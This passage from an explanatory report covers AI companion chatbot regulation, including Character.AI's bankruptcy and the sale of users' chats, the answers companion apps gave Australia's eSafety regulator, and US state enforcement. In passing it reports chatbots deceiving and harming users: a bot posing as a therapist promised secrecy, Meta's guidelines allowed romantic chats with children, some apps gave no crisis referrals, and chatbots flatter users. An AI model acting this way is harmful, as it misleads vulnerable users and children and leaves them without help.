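| Subscription revenue at its peak | $2.8 million |
| Revenue from all sources at its peak | $5.3 million |
| Losses as of August 2026 | $8 million to $9 million |

In an average month of 2026, Character.AI spent more on computing alone than it had ever earned in a month, even after moving to cheaper chips, cutting staff and starting to adapt openly available models instead of building its own. It had also introduced advertising in mid-2025 and in-app purchases in early 2026. Many employees left because they doubted that the company would survive.

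In its filings, Character.AI names regulation and litigation as causes of its bankruptcy, but describes them as adding to existing losses. Koebler (2026), in *Character.ai's Bankruptcy Documents Show the Economics of AI Don't Work*, likewise reports that the company partly blamed its legal costs, but that the business was "wildly unsustainable" without them.

Bot Mutiny quotes no passage from the filings that attributes the bankruptcy to the ban on teen chat. The ban presumably cost the company some revenue, and Anand had expected some teenagers to leave. But even if minors had brought in a fifth of revenue, twice their share of registered accounts, that would have been about $1 million in the company's best month, a small part of the gap. The bankruptcy is therefore weak evidence that protecting teenagers ruins a companion company, and somewhat better evidence that free-flowing chat with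 millions of users was expensive to provide and hard to charge for.

### The fight over the chats

Two days after the filing, the attorneys general of 39 states and the District of Columbia told the court that any sale would have to deal with "outstanding regulatory, safety, and privacy issues". Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Bankruptcy* (2026) describes their notice, in which they raised child safety, age checks and the handling of users' data, and reserved the right to object later. In one example from the notice, a Character.AI chatbot posing as a therapist promised a tester that anything shared would stay "just between you and me".

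The company split its assets into two lots. Disney offered $20 million for a licence to some of the company's intellectual property, excluding the app and the chats. On 14 November the company named Smirks and Pangs Acquisition LLC, which had existed for one day, as the opening bidder for the rest, at $10 million in cash plus some liabilities.

Forty-two attorneys general objected to this second deal later that month. The data on offer included sexual conversations with children and adults, and talk of self-harm and eating disorders, all linked to users' profiles and, for users the company had flagged, to risk scores. As the Illinois Attorney General describes the filing, the coalition's main objections were these:

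- The buyer would not have to follow Character.AI's privacy policy or honour requests to delete data, and could pass the data on without telling anyone.
- Character.AI had told bidders about safety failures and possible legal trouble that it had not disclosed to the court, the states or users.
- The contract named no parent company or investors behind the bidder.
- The chatbot service itself appeared to break state laws against unfair and deceptive practices.

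The states asked the court to reject the terms and the bidder. At a minimum, they wanted any sale to leave out children's chats and other sensitive data and to include conditions protecting users.

Character.AI's privacy policy told users that "we do not sell personal information for monetary consideration", which the states read as a promise that the sale would break. But an earlier Bot Mutiny analysis, linked in the outlet's *Character.AI Chat Sale* (2026), argued that bankruptcy law's special privacy safeguard applies only if a company promised not to transfer user data, and that Character.AI's policy makes no such promise. On 18 November the US Trustee, the Justice Department official who oversees bankruptcies, appointed Lucy L. Thomson as consumer privacy ombudsman in the case.

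The states also wanted to exclude models trained on the sensitive data. Jones supports this because deleting a child's chats does not remove what a model has learned from them, and a model can sometimes reproduce personal information from its training data. The states cited two FTC cases, against WW International and its children's app Kurbo and against the photo app Everalbum, in which the agency ordered the companies to destroy models built on improperly obtained data. Kentucky's claims about Character.AI's training data, by contrast, are still allegations. They may be testable, since Character.AI told its proposed buyer that it kept records of where each model's training data came from.

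In the last week of November, Judge Brendan Shannon allowed Smirks and Pangs to open the bidding, on condition that Character.AI reveal who was behind the bid. Character.AI named Octave Advisors, a New York investment firm, according to Harrison Dupré (2026), in *Bankrupt Chatbot Startup Looking to Sell Troves of Child Data*. The ruling, the latest reported in the case, settled who could bid but left open whether the sale was acceptable.

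Smirks and Pangs won the auction on 1 December with a bid that the company values at over $32 million, including $24.7 million in cash, according to The News International's *Character.ai sells app and ongoing business for $24.7M cash in bankruptcy auction* (2026). Disney won its licence for $20 million. The two bids total about a twentieth of the $1 billion at which investors valued Character.AI in 2023.

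*Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* says that the buyer will not receive under-18 users' accounts or the associated data. The company denies that this is a sale to a "data buyer" and says adults' chats will move with the platform so that people can keep using their accounts. Adams said the new owner was committed to upholding the company's safety standards.

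This partly meets the states' minimum demand, but adults' most sensitive chats would still go to the buyer, as would the AI models. The exclusion also covers only users whom the company has identified as minors, so if a 15-year-old signed up as an adult and the age checks missed them, their chats would be transferred too. Teenagers who stayed for the stories and videos would presumably lose their accounts. It is unclear from the announcement whether the contract now makes the buyer's commitment to privacy binding.

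Shannon had not approved either sale by 5 December. He is due to hear them on 7 and 8 December, and the company hopes to complete both around the end of the month. New York's ban on unsafe chatbot features for minors takes effect on 1 January 2027, so the new owner would face stricter rules almost immediately.

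## What Replika, Nomi and the larger companies said

The FTC did not send orders to Replika, Nomi or two other companion apps, Chai and Kindroid, but state attorneys general wrote to some of them. In August 2025, 44 attorneys general warned 11 chatbot and social media companies, including Replika and Chai, that they would "answer for it" if they knowingly harmed children. In December, 42 attorneys general wrote again and added Nomi and Microsoft to the recipients, according to Chat GPT Is Eating the World's *Warning Letter from 42 State Attorneys General* (2025). They asked the companies to commit by 16 January 2026 to many further safeguards, some of them against sycophancy, the tendency of chatbots to flatter users and agree with them.

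### Replika's adults-only defence

Replika answered the August letter within about a day. In a statement reported in 404 Media's *Attorneys General To AI Chatbot Companies*, a spokesperson said the company shared the attorneys general's commitment to protecting children and had designed Replika only for people aged 18 and over. The spokesperson also said Replika had "robust age-gating at sign-up", content filters, reporting tools, and guardrails that guide users to trusted resources when necessary.

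"Robust" overstates Replika's age check. Hwb, the Welsh Government's education website, says that Replika asks new users for a date of birth but does not verify it. A 15-year-old can therefore get an adult account by entering an earlier birth year.

Eugenia Kuyda, Replika's founder, defended this arrangement in an October 2025 interview with Rödder (2026), published as *AI Can’t Replace a Therapist, But Millions Use It Like One*. Kuyda had stepped down as chief executive early that year but still advised the company, so her views aren't necessarily its policy. When Rödder pointed out that users only have to state their age, Kuyda asked what the alternative would be. She rejected ID checks, saying that most users are over 30, people don't want to show ID, and Replika would have to store government documents alongside extremely sensitive data.

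The privacy argument is good, although Kuyda had just described a version of Replika, then in testing, that could connect to a user's email, calendar and purchases. But there are alternatives to ID checks. Later that month Character.AI said it would estimate users' ages from their behaviour. Age matters a good deal for Replika, too. Rödder noted that the app restricts pornographic content only in the free version, and Kuyda did not dispute this.

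Asked about California's companion bill, Kuyda said, "I don't like it." She thought the industry should develop standards with researchers, and that what regulation can do is ban things. This objection fits AB 1064 much better than SB 243, which bans no product. Kuyda also told Rödder that filters for suicide and self-harm "of course" have to exist, which is close to SB 243's main requirement.

Replika's history weakens Kuyda's argument for leaving standards to the industry. Italian authorities fined the company in 2025 for breaking European data-protection law. Kuyda said the case was mainly about "simple things", such as whether Replika had an age gate, and that it now had one. Replika introduced the gate in 2023, about six years after the app launched.

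An adults-only policy would not free Replika from most of its duties, because Article 47 and much of SB 243 apply regardless of a user's age. Only SB 243's extra duties toward known minors would not apply, whether the service had no minors or had failed to identify them. The reliability of the claim to serve only adults therefore depends on the service's age checks.

California has since closed much of this gap, and an unverified birth date may no longer be enough. According to *Adam's Law* (Eichen and Leong, 2026), SB 1119, which Newsom signed in September 2026, requires operators to either determine every user's age or give everyone the protections meant for minors.

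### What Nomi, Chai and others told Australia

The best evidence of what companion companies did comes from eSafety, Australia's online safety regulator. On 16 October 2025 it sent legal notices to Character.AI, Nomi, Chai and Chub AI, asking how they had protected children between July and September. eSafety's *Findings from transparency notices on AI companion apps* summarises their answers. Most of the data is global, so it also describes the service Americans were getting just before the New York and California laws took effect. eSafety did not test the answers, though companies have little reason to make themselves look worse than they are.

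| Company | Trust and safety staff | Response to self-harm in users' messages, July to September 2025 | Changes made or planned since |
|---|---|---|---|
| Character.AI | 37 | Directed users to help | Age checks; no open-ended chat for under-18s; a tool to detect distress |
| Chai | 6.5 | No referral to help, according to eSafety | No free access in Australia; redirection of some harmful prompts; better user reporting |
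| Nomi | None dedicated, out of 7 employees | No referral to help | Age assurance; better detection of self-harm and child abuse material |
| Chub AI | None dedicated | Did not detect it | Left Australia |

None of the four had robust age assurance. They relied on app-store ratings, users stating their own age, or both. Chai took no action even when it found users below its minimum age, while the other three said they banned or suspended such users. In eSafety's survey of 1,950 Australian children aged 10 to 17, 2% had used a companion app intended for adults. That would be about 50,000 children nationally, too many for a company to assume that its adults-only rule works.

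Nomi's answers to eSafety raise the most concern about compliance with the American laws. Nomi did not send users to a crisis service when it detected self-harm in their messages, and half of its models, including its proprietary one, did not check messages for self-harm. Nomi told eSafety that well-trained language models are better at noticing distress and responding "intuitively and empathetically". Even if that is true, a sympathetic reply does not meet New York's requirement to refer users to crisis services, which took effect five weeks after the period eSafety asked about. Nomi probably meets New York's definition of an AI companion, so if it had changed nothing by 5 November 2025, it was probably breaking the law.

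Nomi added a hidden instruction to every companion to reject child sexual abuse content and the encouragement of self-harm, and it reported work on age assurance. These changes should help, but eSafety's list of Nomi's improvements does not include crisis referrals.

Chai's position is less clear. eSafety found that Chai did not direct users to help, but Chai said that when it detected an intention to self-harm, it switched to a different model that gave "resources and de-escalation". eSafety doesn't reconcile the two accounts. Chai's resources may have fallen short of what eSafety counts as support, or the switch may have happened less reliably than Chai suggested.

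Character.AI did better than the others on most measures. It checked users' messages on all its models and was the only one of the four that eSafety credited with directing people to help. But for adults, these referrals depended on a list of suicide and self-harm terms. That could become a problem in California, where operators must use "evidence-based methods" to measure suicidal thoughts once annual reporting begins. The law firm ZwillGen thinks this wording suggests that simple keyword filtering won't be enough.

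Character.AI announced its ban on open-ended teen chat thirteen days after the Australian notices, but they were not necessarily the only reason for it. The ban was worldwide, and the company was also under pressure from American regulators and lawsuits. Australian teenagers seem to have waited longer for the ban to take effect. eSafety dates the end of their chats to early 2026, although Character.AI had promised to finish by 25 November 2025.

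Chai's main change has a clearer link to Australian law. Chai said that as of 8 March 2026 it no longer offered free access in Australia, and most of the country's new codes on age-restricted material took effect the next day. Companies that break Australia's online safety codes and standards risk penalties of up to A$49.5 million per breach. Australians can still download Chai but must subscribe before chatting. The subscription requirement doesn't verify users' ages, though it will keep out some children because many don't have a bank card.

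Chub AI blocked Australian users on 1 October 2025, about two weeks before eSafety sent its formal notices. eSafety says only that the company decided to leave while the regulator was engaging with it about protecting children. Chub AI may have judged that compliance would cost more than its Australian users were worth. It had hidden explicit companions from Australians since July, but people who searched for some companions saw a message that some content was restricted by law, followed by the advice "Please use a VPN". A VPN would get around the restriction by making the user appear to be in another country.

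### How the larger companies answered the FTC

Of Alphabet, Meta, OpenAI, Snap and xAI, only Snap gave the Associated Press a statement when the FTC's orders arrived, Ortutay (2025) reported in *FTC launches inquiry into the great teenage chatbot companion problem*. Snap called its My AI chatbot "transparent and clear about its capabilities and limitations" and said it looked forward to working with the commission on AI policy that supports American innovation and protects Snap's community. Meta, which also speaks for Instagram, declined to comment. Alphabet, OpenAI and xAI did not immediately respond.

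We can infer little from their silence, because Ortutay's article appeared the day after the FTC announced the orders, and the companies had to give the agency sworn answers anyway. Snap's statement is not much more informative, because a chatbot can be open about its limitations and still keep a 14-year-old talking until 3 a.m., and the FTC had asked in detail about that sort of use.

OpenAI and Meta had announced new safeguards earlier in September, before the orders:

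- OpenAI said parents would be able to link their accounts to their teenager's, switch off features, and get an alert when ChatGPT detected that the teenager was in acute distress. It would also try to pass the most distressing conversations, whatever the user's age, to more capable models.
- Meta said it was now blocking its chatbots from discussing suicide, self-harm, disordered eating or inappropriate romantic subjects with teenagers, and was directing them to expert resources instead.

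The events of August are a more likely cause of these changes than the FTC. Adam Raine's parents sued OpenAI that month. Reuters published internal Meta guidelines that allowed chatbots to have "romantic or sensual" conversations with children, and two senators demanded answers. The attorneys general then sent their letter. OpenAI committed to parental controls before the FTC sent its orders, although the controls were due to start afterward, in the fall.

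In October OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said that ChatGPT would allow adult content. *AI Chatbots’ Coming Age-Verification Headache*, from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, called this contradictory, because OpenAI had stressed teenagers' safety only a month earlier, and took it as evidence that self-regulation is insufficient. The charge of contradiction seems a little unfair, because a company can loosen its rules for adults and tighten them for teenagers as long as it can tell the two apart. But the plan did make mistakes about age more serious, because a teenager whom OpenAI took for an adult would lose the protections and also get the adult content.

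Alphabet's Google has been silent about the FTC inquiry but active in state legislatures. *How Google is drafting AI chatbot laws around the country* (McQue, 2026) reports that technology companies were trying to write chatbot safety rules so that some of their key products would be exempt. Exemptions can matter more than the rules for a company like Google, whose chatbot is a general assistant. New York's newer law, S 9051, leaves less room for such exemptions. Bot Mutiny explains that a customer-service bot or research tool is exempt only if it cannot respond on topics outside its specified purpose, and most general assistants will talk about almost anything.

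### Enforcement in New York and California

In November 2025, just after Article 47 took effect, New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, sent AI companies an open letter reminding them of their new duties. WSHU's *Hochul reminds tech companies about new law on AI chatbots* (2025) reports her warning that young people who turned to AI for friendship without adequate safety standards risked "poor social development and dire outcomes". Letitia James, the attorney general, added that no company should profit from an AI companion that puts its users at risk. Flack Broadcasting's *Governor Hochul announces safeguards for AI companions operating in New York State* (2025) reports that Hochul also said she looked forward to working with companies. Neither outlet quoted a company in reply. The letter asked only for what the law already required, so companies had little need to respond.

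State Senator Kristen Gonzalez claimed in Hoodline's *New York Cracks Down on AI* (2025) that the law was working and that companies were "already changing their policies" to protect children and to monitor content such as medical, legal or financial advice. She named no companies. Article 47 does not cover medical, legal or financial advice, so at least some of the changes she described probably had other causes.

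James does not appear to have brought a public case under Article 47 by early December 2026, thirteen months after it took effect. She may have been investigating privately or warning companies informally, but Nomi's answers to eSafety suggest that at least one company was a plausible target. *New York AG seeks child safety and privacy safeguards in Character.AI bankruptcy* (2026) reports that James joined the other attorneys general in that bankruptcy case.

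Her office may have lacked the staff. On 17 November 2026 James announced a unit devoted to AI, led by Cristy Phillips, a former special counsel in her office. *New York creates AI enforcement unit to target scams and privacy threats* (2026) reports that the office was still building the team. The unit's work will include scams, data security and the state's new law on the largest AI developers, so it will have to divide its time between these and companion chatbots.

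According to the same report, S 9051, New York's ban on unsafe chatbot features for minors, takes effect in June 2027. Levy gave 1 January. June is probably right, since it appears in the later account and seems to come from the office that will enforce the law. If so, whoever buys Character.AI will have about half a year to prepare rather than a few days.

No private lawsuit under SB 243 seems to have attracted public attention by early December 2026, eleven months after the law took effect. Plaintiffs may prefer older claims, such as negligence or wrongful death, which can bring far more than SB 243's minimum damages. Some may have included SB 243 alongside other claims without anyone reporting it.

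On 14 October 2026, eight states sued OpenAI. Levy reports that they accused it of breaking state consumer-protection laws by hurting children and deceiving adults. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) discusses these complaints and five from private plaintiffs. The states filed separately, but they used the same lawyers and their complaints share large identical passages. New York and California were not among the eight states, which did not need a companion-chatbot law to sue.
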